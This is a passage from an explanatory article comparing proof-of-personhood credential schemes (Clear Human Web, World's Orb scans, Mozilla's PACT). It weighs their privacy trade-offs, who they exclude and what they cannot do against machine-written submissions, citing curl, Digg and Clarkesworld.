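Adler and colleagues reply that the likely alternative is worse, because websites that can't keep machines out may demand names and documents from everyone. This is already happening with age checks. In US states that require them, according to research Porcelli cites, a single provider serves more than 60% of the sites that verify visitors and often asks for face photos or government IDs. A token that reveals one fact would clearly be better for privacy than these checks, but worse on a site that now asks for nothing.

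These credentials are most likely to exclude people without identity documents or devices. Porcelli acknowledges that his design leaves out residents of countries outside the scheme and anyone without a phone or other device that runs the wallet. A refugee whose documents have expired could be a careful, honest contributor and still be treated as a machine. World requires no documents, but users must visit an Orb to have body features scanned, and they cannot change those features if the data leaks.

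PACT is the most forgiving of the three because visitors without an endorsement could still solve a CAPTCHA or create an account, as they do now. But Mozilla itself says that bots solve CAPTCHAs faster and more reliably than people, so attackers could use the same route. Sites could make this route stricter, but that would also make it harder for the people it is meant to help.

### Real people with chatbots

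None of these credentials shows who or what wrote a page. In the Clear Human Web, publishers also get a badge proving that a person vouched for the site's domain name, but Porcelli admits that a machine may have written everything on the site. His design also lets people hand their tokens to a program, and PACT would let AI agents carry their users' credentials. Either way, the software gets no more access than its owner could have had.

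Credentials would have helped curl, whose banned reporters came back under new names the next day, and Digg, where fake accounts voted. They would have helped *Organization Science* and Clarkesworld much less, because many of the extra submissions there probably came from real people who each submitted a machine-written text under one name. A streaming service could use credentials to limit how many songs each person uploads, but a limit high enough for a busy record label would also let someone with a song generator upload just as many.
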